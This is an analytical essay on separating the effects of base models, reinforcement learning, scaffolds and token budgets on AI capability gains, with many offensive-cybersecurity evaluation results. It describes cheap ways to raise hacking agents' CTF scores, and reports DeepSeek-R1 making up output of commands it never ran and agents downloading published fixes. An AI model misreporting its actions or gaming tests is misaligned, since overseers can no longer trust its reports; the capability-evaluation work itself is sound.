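Researchers have relied heavily on two pairs of models from the start of the reasoning era, and both pairs have problems. DeepSeek built its reasoning model R1 on the same base as its V3 chat model. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* notes that DeepSeek had already trained V3 partly on the output of an earlier version of R1. Both models therefore had some of the benefit of reasoning training, so comparing them will tend to understate that benefit.

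The other pair is Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in its October 2024 version, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It is unlikely that only post-training changed between them, because their training data have different dates. An earlier edition of Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* lists April 2024 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card* gives November 2024 for the newer model's web data. Anthropic may have continued pretraining the old base on newer text or started from a new one. Anthropic did describe 3.7 without extended thinking as an upgraded version of 3.5, which Anson Ho and Arden Berg, in their Epoch AI analysis, took as a sign that the two share a base.

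OpenAI's models are also hard to pair by base model. Ho and Berg compared o3 with GPT-4o but thought it very possible that OpenAI had built o3 on GPT-4.1. In all these cases, the older model had already been through ordinary post-training, so the comparison measures only what reasoning training added to a finished chat model, not the value of post-training as a whole.

Getting the base model wrong can also mislead evaluators about which tasks will improve. *What Will Post-Training Fix?* (2026) looks at problems that a model rarely solves before RL. It reports that when separate groups ran RL on the same base model, the resulting models improved on mostly the same problems, whereas a different base improved on largely different ones. Results from one pair may therefore be a poor guide to what similar RL would do for a model with another base.

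### Splitting a gain into RL and inference

In August 2025, Ho and Berg made an early attempt to separate the effect of post-training from that of pretraining scale. They expressed the improvement as a compute-equivalent gain (CEG). For OpenAI's models, they fitted an S-shaped curve relating pretraining compute to scores, then used it to estimate how much compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, it would have needed about 9 times as much. Estimates for other model pairs and benchmarks ranged from 1 to 100 times, with a central estimate of about 10.

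With the Claude pair they could go further, because testers can switch 3.7's extended thinking off. They treated the gain from 3.5 to 3.7 without extended thinking as the effect of reasoning training, and the additional gain with it on as the effect of inference. Each accounted for roughly half. (These gains multiply, so for a total of 10 each half would be a factor of about 3.2.)

The weakness is that 3.7 writes more even with extended thinking off, so the part that Ho and Berg assigned to training includes some extra inference. They acknowledged this, and in October 2025 Toby Ord, in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, used their data to correct for it. Ord, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, also assumed that the two Claude models share a base. His calculation has four steps:

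1. Plot the newer model's score at each thinking setting against the number of tokens it used, *n*, on a logarithmic scale. The points lie close to a straight line, score = *a* + *b* log₁₀ *n*.
2. Find the height of the line at *n*_old, the number of tokens the older model used. This estimates how the newer model would score if it wrote no more than the older one.
3. Subtract the older model's actual score from that height. The difference is the RL part.
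4. Subtract the height of the line at *n*_old from the newer model's best score. This is the inference part.

The results, in percentage points, were:

| Benchmark | RL part | Inference part | Inference share of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 (school competition problems) | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| Mock AIME | 4 | 45 | 92% |

On MATH level 5, the newer model used up to 30 times as many tokens as the older one. Scores rose 28 points over that range, or about 19 points for each tenfold increase in tokens (28/log₁₀ 30). At that rate, doubling the tokens adds nearly 6 points, as much as the entire RL part. This partly explains why Ho and Berg attributed more of the gain to training, since they compared models whose answers differed in length by a factor of two or more. The two estimates also use different units, so they could differ even with perfect data.

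The shares depend on how long the newer model may think. If testers had allowed it only 3 times as many tokens as the older model, the inference part would be about 9 points on the same line, or 60% of the gain instead of 82%. Scores also can't follow a straight line all the way to 0% or 100%, so Ord tried S-shaped curves on the mock AIME, where this matters most. The RL part was still much smaller than the inference part.

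Ord argues that if he is wrong about the models sharing a base, his conclusion would only be stronger, because any improvement in the base would have inflated the gain he credits to RL. That is right for the 6 points on MATH level 5, but a better base might also have made long reasoning more productive. Some of the 28 points credited to long reasoning could then be due to pretraining.

A larger problem with reading the table as a defeat for post-training is that RL taught the model to use long reasoning in the first place, as Ord himself says. The inference part is what the newer model gained from more tokens, and the older model might have gained much less. If it would have gained nothing, all 34 points on MATH level 5 depended on RL. If it could have gained 10 points from 30 times as many tokens, 24 did. Ord's charts have only one data point for the older model, so they can't show how much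 it would have gained. They do show that most of the benefit of post-training came through longer answers, which cost more every time someone uses the model.

### Whether more RL can keep producing gains

Ord argued in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (November 2025) that RL would soon stop being cheap to expand. The paper's central claim is that developers need 10,000 times as much RL compute to match the benefit of 100 times as much inference.

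OpenAI published two charts with o1 that show how the model's AIME score rose with compute. In one, 100 times more inference compute raised the score from about 20% to 80%. In the other, 100 times more RL compute raised it from about 33% to 66%. Ord reads the slope for RL as almost exactly half the slope for inference, so RL needs twice as many tenfold increases in compute to produce the same gain. Matching the gain from 100 times more inference compute would therefore take 10,000 times more RL compute.

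The rounded scores alone would give a factor closer to 4,000, so the estimate depends heavily on reading the charts precisely. But a later chart from OpenAI supports Ord's figure. Across o1 and o3, increasing RL by a factor of 10,000 raised the AIME score from about 26% to 88%. Under Ord's rule, 10 times more RL should also be worth about 3 times more inference. OpenAI gave o3 about 10 times as much RL as o1, and o3 needed about a third as many tokens for the same score. GPT-5 had a similar advantage over o3, but that fits the rule only if OpenAI again increased RL tenfold, and outsiders don't know whether it did.

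If the rule holds, the total compute needed to scale RL further rises steeply once RL is no longer a small part of training. If RL starts at 1% of pretraining compute, a tenfold increase in RL raises the total by only about 9%. But a chart from xAI suggested that its Grok 4 model had used as much compute for RL as for pretraining, and another tenfold increase from there would make the total 5.5 times as large. Ord expected perhaps one or two more jumps in reasoning beyond GPT-5 before further RL scaling required a large increase in total compute.

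Epoch AI's reply, *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (February 2026), accepts that RL brings much of its benefit by making longer outputs useful, and that extra inference is often more efficient for tasks the model can already solve that way. But RL can also make a model succeed at tasks that it could not do before with any amount of inference, so Ord's exchange rate between RL and inference doesn't apply to those tasks.

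The reply's main objection to the 10,000 figure is that it rests on little data. OpenAI removed the numbers from the compute axis of the original charts, and Ord had to read slopes from a few points. Better RL methods can also change the slope. In one published comparison, an improved recipe gained more than twice as much from each increase in compute as GRPO, a common RL method, though at a much smaller scale than o1 or o3. OpenAI had little reason to make RL efficient while it was a small part of the budget, and has probably improved it since. These are good reasons to treat Ord's rule as a description of OpenAI's early reasoning models and a weak basis for predicting later ones.

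Epoch AI also argues that the cost of reaching a fixed level of capability falls by a factor of very roughly 5 to 10 a year. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score around 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million to reach the same score. Allowing for its higher price per token, the cost fell about threefold in eight months. This weakens Ord's economic argument. Longer reasoning also can't explain the improvement, since GPT-5.2 used about a ninth of the tokens, but either better post-training or a better base model could.

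### Testing agents before and after post-training

Comparisons in mathematics and science usually involve questions with short answers. It is harder to test whether post-training does as much for agents, which must take many steps and recover from mistakes, because a base model can't work with a scaffold. A developer could fine-tune it first, but that would change the model being tested.

Qin, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training*, get around this with a method they call ASAP. They give the base model text that looks like the log of an agent already at work, with the first three steps copied from a post-trained model. The base model continues the log, and the software runs each command the model writes and adds the result to the log. If the model tries to submit without changing anything, or keeps repeating itself, it gets one hint, and a second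 failure of the same kind ends the attempt.

The format of the log strongly affected the base model's score. On a sample of 100 tasks, the base version of MiMo-V2.5, an open model, solved 15% when the log used a rigid data format called JSON and 42% when it used a looser mix of ordinary text and tags. Anyone who tested the base model only with JSON would have wrongly attributed those 27 points to post-training.

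Qin and colleagues then tested nine checkpoints from the pretraining of their own 30-billion-weight model on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software faults. After general pretraining and a further stage on higher-quality text, the model solved 10.15% of them. In the next stage the developers added records that resembled agents' work and trained the model on longer texts, and the score rose to 27.30%. Two more stages raised it only to 30.65%. Most of the improvement therefore came in one stage of pretraining, before any RL, when the kind of data and the length of the texts changed. This supports neither the view that RL drives agent skills nor the view that scale does. The experiment can't separate the effects of the two changes because they happened together.

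The step from base to post-trained model was also large:

| | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, base | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, post-trained | MiMo-V2.5, base | MiMo-V2.5, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved on one attempt | 34% | 49% | 38% | 74% |
| Valid new edit after a failed test | 32% | 64% | 28% | 57% |
| Attempts that ended in an explicit submission | 21% | 52% | 27% | 89% |
| Attempts that produced no change to the code | 23% | 13% | 35% | 2% |

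Qin and colleagues call this comparison descriptive because the base models used ASAP and the post-trained models used an ordinary scaffold, but the details still help explain the gain. The base models could already edit and test code, but they often stopped halfway or failed to try again. Post-training made them much more likely to finish a task. With eight attempts at each task, the Qwen base solved 56% at least once, more than its post-trained version solved in a single attempt. The MiMo base solved 59% with eight attempts, well below the 74% its post-trained version solved in one.

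The two base models scored within 4 points of each other, but after post-training by different developers they were 25 points apart. This is some of the better evidence that post-training can determine which of two models scores higher. But when Qin and colleagues fine-tuned four base models on the same 70,000 examples, their ranking stayed the same, and the gap between the best and the worst narrowed from 27 points to 19. A weak base was therefore still a disadvantage under identical post-training.

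Average scores can also hide losses. *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (2026) compares base and post-trained models on agent tasks, with 128 attempts per task. In all 42 combinations of model and benchmark, the base model solved at least one task that the post-trained model never solved. A low score after post-training therefore doesn't guarantee that the base model lacked the ability.

### When reasoning training does not carry over

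The tasks in METR's *DeepSeek-R1 Evaluation Results* (2025) are closer to dangerous capabilities. METR tested R1 on 76 agent tasks covering cyberattacks, AI research, software engineering and a model's ability to copy itself to other machines. R1 had a 50% chance of success on tasks that take human experts about 35 minutes, compared with about 33 minutes for V3. On two benchmarks of short programming problems, LiveCodeBench and Codeforces, R1 beat V3 by 30 and 38 points.

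METR found it striking that R1 did much better on problems like those its developers could easily check and reward, but hardly better on long tasks with tools. If reasoning training raised ability in general, it should have helped on both. R1 sometimes made up the output of a command it had never run, or ignored the instruction to issue one command at a time. It also had trouble fixing its own errors.

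The small difference between R1 and V3 may partly reflect how R1 was tested. METR noticeably improved R1's results on practice tasks with less than a week of work on its scaffold, and thought that more elicitation might reveal more capability. The small difference is also less surprising because V3 had already been trained on R1's output. But METR suspected that R1 mainly lacked post-training for work as an agent, and that even basic training of this kind could help it significantly.

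Developers have since done that training. Cursor, for example, runs its RL in copies of the environment where programmers use the model, with the same tools. R1's result is therefore a poor guide to what RL does for agents in 2026. It is still a good reason not to assume that a gain in mathematics will bring a similar gain in hacking, unless the model was trained on hacking or very similar tasks.

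## The case for scaffolds and inference budgets, and ablation experiments

METR improved R1's results on practice tasks in less than a week by changing the scaffold but not the weights. On the scaffold-and-budget view, such work explains much of the apparent progress between models, because a new model often gets better software and a larger budget than its predecessor. Ord's finding that most of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's gain came through longer answers also supports this view. In 2026, the security firm AISLE used tests of small models to make a similar argument about hacking.

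### One benchmark under successive scaffolds

The best historical example is InterCode CTF, a set of 100 hacking exercises at high-school level. Its developers reported in 2023 that GPT-4 solved 40 of them. In March 2024 Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 1.0 solved 24 of 81, and that September an agent with special interactive tools, EnIGMA, solved 72 of 100. By December, *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues, 2024) had reported 81 of 85, or 95%, with a fairly simple agent.

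These teams used different models and slightly different lists of tasks, so we can't attribute the whole rise to scaffolds. But Turtayev and colleagues also ran one model, GPT-4o, in the original setup, which allowed ten actions per task, showed the model only its last five and cut off each output at 500 characters. GPT-4o solved 30% of the tasks in one attempt and 50% in ten. The researchers then gave it a full history of its actions, more preinstalled tools and a stricter format for commands. They also used a method called ReAct, in which the model writes a thought before each action and sees the result before the next. With these changes, GPT-4o solved 83%. The final agent also used a plan written by o1-preview and was allowed 30 turns per task and five attempts.

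This is the strongest kind of evidence for the scaffold view. If GPT-4o's score had stayed at 30% and a later model had scored 83% in the better setup, the 53-point gap would have looked like the result of new training. The same researchers cite Google's Project Naptime, which used better agent design to raise scores on two parts of a Meta hacking benchmark from 5% to 100% and from 24% to 76%.

One possible objection is that the agent may have memorised some answers. It sometimes submitted flags that belonged to other tasks, so OpenAI's training data probably included some of the exercises. When the researchers told the agent to submit flags without solving the tasks, it got nine right, though seven of those tasks were probably easy. Memorisation on that scale could help explain why GPT models started ahead of Gemini, but it would account for only a small part of GPT-4o's improvement.

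### How a scaffold ablation works

To build a scaffold ablation, testers run a complete agent on a fixed set of tasks, then change one part of its setup, run the tasks again and compare the scores. Turtayev and colleagues did this with their final agent:

| Change to the agent | Tasks solved, out of 85 |
|---|---|
| None | 81 |
| Commands time out after 10 seconds instead of 5 minutes | 78 |
| No extra software packages | 78 |
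| No planning step | 78 |
| 10 turns per task instead of 30 | 77 |
| Original command format | 73 |
| GPT-4o-mini in place of GPT-4o | 71 |

Swapping in a smaller model reduced the number of tasks solved more than any single change to the scaffold or budget. The losses from the five changes above it add up to 21 tasks, yet GPT-4o in the original setup, even with ten attempts, solved 38 fewer tasks than the final agent. Some of the difference must come from parts that this ablation left in place, such as ReAct. Some may come from parts that make up for each other. An agent with 30 turns has time to work around a missing tool, and an agent with the right tool may not need 30 turns, so removing either one alone makes both look unimportant.

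Small drops may also be chance. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, argue that most scaffold comparisons lack an obvious control, rerunning the same agent unchanged. They cite an experiment in which ten runs of one unchanged agent on SWE-bench Verified, the set of software repairs, differed by up to 6 points. They calculate that a test with 45 tasks would detect a difference of a dozen points only about half the time. Several drops in the table are below 4 points.

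Even a precise ablation of one model measures only how much the setup helps that model. To explain a jump between two models, testers also have to run the older model in the newer setup. Many cyber evaluations don't allow this comparison. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) reports tests of GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex, Qwen-3.7-Max in Qwen Code and Kimi-2.6 in Kimi Code. If GPT-5.5 beats Kimi-2.6, the cause could be the model, the harness or both. Only Claude Opus 4.7, GLM-5.1 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro shared a harness, Anthropic's Claude Code.

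### What eight GPU-hours can add

Instead of removing parts from a finished agent, a team led from Princeton University started with an ordinary one and measured how far a small budget could improve it. Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, used one open model throughout, Qwen2.5-32B-Coder-Instruct, inside an existing scaffold for CTFs. They allowed no help from a stronger model or from human experts, and tried five kinds of improvement:

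- **Repeated sampling:** the agent starts the task afresh, up to *k* times.
- **More rounds:** each attempt can include more exchanges with the computer. The standard limit was 20, and the researchers tried limits from 10 to 30.
- **Prompt refinement:** after a failure, the model reads the record of the attempt and rewrites the task prompt for the next one.
- **Self-training:** the researchers fine-tune the model on its own successful attempts at practice tasks.
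- **Workflow refinement:** the model proposes changes to its own scaffold, using the scores of earlier versions on the practice tasks as a guide.

The main test was InterCode CTF. After dropping ten unsolvable tasks, the researchers kept 54 for practice and 36 for the test. For repeated sampling they ran each task *n* = 12 times, counted the successes *c*, and estimated pass@k as

pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*)/C(*n*, *k*)

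where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs from *n*. The fraction is the share of those choices that contain no success. For a task with 3 successes in 12 runs, pass@1 is 25% and pass@4 is about 75%. The formula doesn't suit prompt refinement, because each attempt there depends on the last one, so the researchers simply checked whether any attempt in the sequence succeeded.

The unimproved agent had an average pass@1 of 0.58. With 8 hours of computation on an H100 GPU, costing less than $36, the researchers raised this by more than 40%, to above 0.81. On 36 tasks, that is an increase from about 21 solved to at least 29. Prompt refinement produced the largest gain. It needs only one extra model call per retry and was a more efficient way to search than starting over with the same prompt.

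Self-training improved the model with only 33 successful attempts to learn from. After five passes through them, the model beat the original on the test tasks at every value of *k*. Ten passes made its attempts too similar, which lowered its score when it had many tries. Workflow refinement also found better scaffolds, but the practice scores that guided the search were noisy.

Part of the headline gain comes from a change in measurement, because the baseline counts one attempt and the best result counts success in any of several. Self-training also changes the model's weights, which makes it a form of post-training, so the study is not purely a scaffold ablation. It still shows that a large gain on a hacking test is possible without a new base model or a developer's resources. But the exercises are easy by current standards and the experiment used a single model from 2024, so the 40% figure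 is not a forecast for newer models or harder tasks.

### Why resettable environments give larger gains

Most of these methods need an environment that testers can reset, which Wei and colleagues call non-stateful. One example is a program that the agent can copy and analyse on its own machine. A failed attempt wastes only computation, and the flag confirms success, so the agent can keep trying until one attempt works. Pass@k is a sensible measure of the risk in this case.

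A stateful environment keeps a record of what the agent has done. For example, a login page may lock an account after several wrong passwords. In such an environment the agent gets only one attempt (*k* = 1), so it can't use repeated sampling or prompt refinement. It can use more rounds within that attempt, but it can't undo a mistake. Self-training and workflow refinement still help because they happen beforehand, but they take more computation, since someone must collect practice tasks and run many evaluations. With a small budget, most of the gains therefore come in environments that can be reset.

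The same scaffold work could therefore produce a big jump on CTFs and a much smaller one against a live network. The ability to retry also affects how to interpret results from cyber ranges, which testers can reset between attempts. AISI reports that GPT-5.5 completed "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10 attempts. For an attacker with one chance at a similar network, the relevant figure is closer to that 30% success rate per attempt than to the 100% implied by counting any success in ten attempts.

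Wei and colleagues recommend that evaluators assess the two kinds of environment separately and raise the number of attempts and rounds until scores stop improving. The earlier cyber evaluations they reviewed used between 1 and 30 attempts per task.

### How far larger token budgets help

Until late 2025, evaluators had some reason to keep budgets small. Many models lost track of long tasks or failed to recover from mistakes, so more tokens mostly added expense. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that this had changed. AISI and Irregular, a company that tests the security capabilities of AI models, reran some of their private tasks on models released before and during November 2025. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. AISI's software condensed the history of long attempts to fit in the model's working memory, and Irregular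 did something similar.

Recent models made productive use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than is typical in the field, and solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only between 10 million and 50 million tokens. Over the range tested, AISI's results roughly followed a logarithmic rule:

success rate ≈ *a* + *b* log₂(tokens)

Each doubling of the token budget adds the same *b* points. In AISI's example, a model that solves 5% of tasks at 2 million tokens might solve 30% at 50 million, which is a gain of about 5.4 points for each of about 4.6 doublings. The next 5.4 points would require another 50 million tokens per attempt, so gains from larger budgets start cheap but become expensive. At the 50-million-token limit, AISI's attempts cost about $10 on average and always less than $60.

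An attacker may care less about a high success rate than about the cost of one success. Irregular proposed measuring this as the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. This figure is high at tiny budgets, where almost no attempts succeed, and falls as successes appear. It rises again once extra tokens go mainly to attempts that have already gone wrong.

AISI said it could not precisely separate the scaffold's contribution from the model's. But it used the same type of scaffold for old and new models, so the scaffold alone is unlikely to explain why the newer models gained more from a larger budget. This qualifies the scaffold-and-budget view, since the larger budget produced the extra points only because the newer models could use it.

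The effect of a larger inference budget also depends on the task. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, AISI researchers found that all ten models tested on 71 CTFs were still improving at 50 million tokens. On the software benchmark SWE-Bench Pro, raising the budget from 16 million to 30 million tokens added only 0.3 points. On the medical benchmark HealthBench, models gained about 0.3 points from a budget hundreds of times larger than usual. Gains on long hacking tasks are therefore a poor guide to how much a larger budget would help with biology questions.

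Even in hacking, some models gain little from extra tokens. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), a joint testing exercise, compared limits of 2.5 million and 5 million tokens. On Cybench, a set of about 40 professional-level CTFs, one model did almost no better with the higher limit, and the testers suspected it was using its tokens unproductively.

*CT0* (2026), a report on a cybersecurity model, shows how a very small budget can largely determine a result. The model had one attempt and at most five steps on each of Cybench's 171 subtasks, and 117 of them ended without an answer.

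### Time horizons and the value of a larger budget

A time horizon expresses the effect of a budget in units that are easier to interpret than points on a test. METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). Testers time skilled humans on a set of tasks, run the AI agent on the same tasks, and fit a curve for how its chance of success falls as tasks get longer:

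*p*(*t*) = 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

Here *t* is the time a human needs, β sets how steeply success declines, and the horizon *h* is the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time. An 80% horizon is shorter than a 50% horizon, and is a quarter of it if β is 1, so AISI's 80% figures are not directly comparable with 50% figures from other groups. A three-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a human three hours, not to how long the agent works.

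Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, applied this method to hacking in 2026 with 291 tasks and ten professional security experts. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, GPT-5.3 Codex had a 50% horizon of 3.1 hours with 2 million tokens and 10.5 hours with 10 million. Lyptus also estimated that horizons had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. The increase from 3.1 to 10.5 hours is about 1.8 doublings, so the gain from five times as many tokens equaled roughly ten months of progress at that rate. Some of the gain may be luck, because a second run gives a model another chance at tasks it narrowly failed. Repeating the test at 2 million tokens would measure how much.

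AISI's trend is strong evidence against attributing all of the improvement to budgets and scaffolds. To keep its results comparable over time, AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task and uses a simple scaffold. Without the cap, the latest models would also solve too many tasks for AISI to calculate a horizon. AISI's February 2026 estimate that the horizon doubles every 4.7 months came from tests under these limits. Newer models may use each token better, but that is an improvement in the models.

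### Why one scaffold may suit one model unfairly

Giving every model the same scaffold removes one difference between them, but that scaffold can suit some models better than others. *Catastrophic Cyber Capabilities Benchmark (3CB)* (2024) reports tests of 14 models on 15 hacking challenges, using several formats for the commands a model sends to the computer. GPT-4o's completion rate was 24.7 percentage points higher with XML than with JSON, while the format made much less difference to Claude 3 Opus. A test that used only JSON would have understated GPT-4o's hacking ability.

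Post-training can create the same bias, as in Cursor's comparison of Composer 2 with Kimi K2.5. Liu and Han cite research in which models fine-tuned on records from one harness lost as much as 29 points in another, while base models varied far less. Scores also depend on the adapter that connects the harness to the benchmark. In another experiment Liu and Han cite, one harness scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter and 73.4% with a full one.

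Testers can instead look for the best scaffold for each model, as 3CB did for every combination of model and challenge. This gives a better estimate of what each model can do, but a model can then score higher because testers worked harder on its setup. For attribution, it helps to report both the score in a shared scaffold and the best score found, along with how much effort went into finding it.

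### Crossing several models with several scaffolds

In some comparisons, changing the scaffold shifts a model's score by tens of percentage points. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites results on a small version of SWE-bench Verified, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% with the SWE-Agent scaffold and 34% with HAL Generalist. With the same change, GPT-5 fell from 46% to 12% and o4-mini lost nearly 48 points. On GAIA, a test of general assistants, *Mingbird* (2026) cites differences of up to 28 points between scaffolds for a single model.

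But SWE-Agent was built for software tasks and HAL Generalist for many kinds of work. The comparison shows that an unsuitable scaffold can ruin a score, not that better scaffolds drive progress among agents that already work well. The gap between the two models was also 22 points with either scaffold.

Liu and Han tested harnesses that people actually use. They ran seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, a minimal harness with a single tool, and repeated many of the runs unchanged. These are some of their results on the 45 hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified, given as the average number of tasks solved per run:

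| Model | Claude Code | mini-SWE-agent | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 10.5 | 14 | 11 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 23.5 | 20.5 | 27 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36.3 | 37 | 38 |

The choice of model mattered far more than the choice of harness. No harness was consistently best across the seven models. At the median, switching harness changed the outcome of 13% of tasks, the same share as rerunning the same harness. The paper also cites a separate benchmark, Agents' Last Exam, on which scores spanned 4.9 points across five harnesses with the model fixed, and 16.8 points across twelve models with the harness fixed.

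There were exceptions. OpenCode beat mini-SWE-agent by 14 points with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, but on a larger set of tasks it trailed both rivals by 8 to 9 points with Qwen3.8-27B. The deficit coincided with responses that hit a length limit, which OpenCode did not continue. A new tool can also raise a score without making the agent better at the task. Liu and Han had to discard early runs with web access because the agent downloaded the published fix in 71% of the DeepSeek and Qwen attempts.

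*MedicalHarness* (2026) describes a way to summarise such experiments by dividing the variation in scores into a model effect, a harness effect, an interaction between them, and differences between repeated runs. Its "harness share" is the harness effect plus the interaction, as a fraction of the total. Counting the whole interaction towards the harness favours the scaffold view, because an interaction such as OpenCode's advantage with one DeepSeek model depends as much on the model as on the harness.

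### Whether stronger models need less scaffolding

The most direct evidence from hacking comes from Bouchari, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous LLM Agents & CTFs*. They tested agents on 30 web-based CTFs, beginning with a single agent that did everything. A second version added an evaluator, which reviewed each action before it ran, and a third also added a planner. They ran each agent three times per task:

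| Model and scaffold | Tasks solved at least once, out of 30 | Successful runs, out of 90 | Average cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, single agent | 9 | not given | $1.43 |
| GPT-5, single agent | 19 | 45 | $0.90 |
| GPT-5, with evaluator | 19 | 50 | $0.64 |
| GPT-5, with planner and evaluator | 19 | 53 | $0.59 |

Changing the model more than doubled the number of tasks solved, while the more elaborate scaffolds added none. Those scaffolds did raise GPT-5's success rate per run from 50% to 59% and lower its cost. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code also solved 19 tasks, with one run per task. The model change doesn't isolate the effect of training, because GPT-5 reasons at length before it acts, so switching to it probably raised the inference budget too.

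METR found a similar limit to what elaborate scaffolds add. The forum post *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* argues that much of the recent progress in real use came from Claude Code and Codex, and that METR missed it by testing models in its own software. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compares these products with its simpler scaffolds. When METR repeatedly resampled its results, Claude Opus 4.5 did better in Claude Code than in a plain ReAct loop in 50.7% of the samples, or about even. GPT-5 did better in Codex than in METR's Triframe scaffold in only 14.5%. Raising the limit for Claude Code from 8 million to 32 million tokens barely changed the measured time horizon.

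This result is evidence against the idea that evaluators miss a large jump whenever they use a simple scaffold. It doesn't establish how much Claude Code and Codex help people at work, because both are designed for a user who checks in, and GPT-5 sometimes ended a test by offering further help to a user who wasn't there. METR also said its adaptation of the two products was rough.

The broader claim that stronger models depend less on their scaffolds has mixed support. *Harness-Bench* (2026) compares ten models in seven harnesses on 274 general tasks. Higher-scoring models varied less across harnesses when the pass mark was 0.8 out of 1 (rank correlation −0.73), but this pattern disappeared when only full credit counted (+0.16). With just ten models, neither figure is precise. AISI's researchers found that newer models gained less from splitting a fixed budget among several attempts, and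 often did better with one long attempt. Stronger models may therefore need fewer elaborate workarounds and make better use of a large budget.

Many of the most important jumps are reported without an ablation. Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* reports that success on the company's hardest private tasks rose from near zero in mid-2025 to about 60% by late that year. Both the models and the scaffolds changed over that period, and Irregular credits a combination of better reasoning, training data and tools. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes CTFs that novices found very hard with eight hours and a chatbot from August 2025, but that non-experts can now solve with agents. Here too, both the model and the software changed. Running the mid-2025 models in the newer scaffolds, with the same budget, would show how much of each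 jump the older models could have made.

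## The case that the causes cannot be cleanly separated

Rerunning older models in newer scaffolds would show what those models could have done, but it wouldn't establish a fixed share of a jump that is due to the scaffold, because the same scaffold may raise a newer model's score more. According to the interaction view, this problem affects every pair of causes. If the effects of the base model, post-training, scaffold and budget multiply, asking what share of a jump each one caused is like asking how much of a field's area comes from its length. Cyber ranges are the extreme case, because the model and the scaffold each score zero without the other, so one could credit either with the whole score.

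### One jump, two orders

Suppose the invented scores from the earlier example of a new model and a new setup came instead from a developer who replaced both the base model and the post-training, and tested all four combinations:

| | Old post-training | New post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Old base | 10% | 25% |
| New base | 20% | 60% |

The split again depends on which change is counted first. The new base accounts for 10 of the 50 points if it comes first and 35 if it comes second, which leaves 40 or 15 for post-training. Developers pretrain a model before they post-train it, but they also put new post-training on an old base, so there is no single historical order to follow.

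The half of the jump that appears only when both change is the interaction term:

60 − 20 − 25 + 10 = 25 points

A common way to divide such a gain is the Shapley value from game theory, which averages each cause's contribution over every order in which the causes could be added. The base gets (10 + 35)/2 = 22.5 points and post-training (40 + 15)/2 = 27.5. These shares always add up to the whole jump.

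The averaging hides the interaction by giving half of it to each cause. This even split is a convention, and very different results can produce the same shares. If the new base alone had scored 32.5%, and the new post-training on the old base had scored 37.5% instead of 25%, there would have been no interaction, but the Shapley shares would still be 22.5 and 27.5. Anyone judging the danger of an old base model needs to know how it scores with the new post-training, which can't be determined from the shares.

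The size of the interaction also depends on the unit. In the table, the new base doubles the original score and the new post-training multiplies it by 2.5, so if the effects multiplied, the two together would score 50%. That leaves only 10 points of the actual 60% unexplained. Multiplying compute-equivalent gains can also give the wrong total. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* reports a total gain of 7.9 times from combining several improvements to pretraining methods, while multiplying their separate gains predicted 21.7 times.

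Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, fitted a formula to the results of more than 200 language models, then used Shapley shares to divide the improvement in next-word prediction between larger scale and better pretraining methods. They attributed about 41% of the gain between a 2012 model and a 2016 one to better methods, but only about 5% of the gain between a 2018 model and GPT-2, released in 2019. Developers had often introduced larger scale and better methods together, which makes their effects hard to separate in the data. A Shapley calculation can't fix this, because it only divides up what the fitted formula predicts.

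### Evidence that the causes depend on each other

Larger models often gain more from the same prompt, as Davidson and colleagues noted for step-by-step reasoning. *The Interplay of Harness Design and Post-Training in LLM Agents* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern for scaffolds in a text simulation of household tasks. The plainest scaffold gave the agent a one-line description of each tool. The richest gave fuller descriptions, listed the tools that would work at each step and noted what the agent was carrying. On the hardest type of task, OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini succeeded 17% of the time with the plainest scaffold and 61% with the richest. Two Qwen models with 3 and 7 billion weights scored zero in most of the scaffolds. GPT-5 Mini also reasoned at length, so its size may not be the main reason it gained more.

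The same addition can even help one model and hurt another. In *More Is Not Always Better*, Liu (2026) asked agents that already had tools to review their own work after each step. On a question-answering test scored from 0 to 1, this lowered an 8-billion-weight Llama model's score from 0.284 to 0.212 but raised the 70-billion-weight version's from 0.369 to 0.441. The smaller model's drop averaged only 0.04 over ten runs, and Liu ran the larger model just once.

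The base model and RL can interact too. In *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026), the starting model that reasoned best on one test before RL did not produce the best model afterward. But Shen and colleagues' chess models largely kept their ranking through RL, so this does not always happen.

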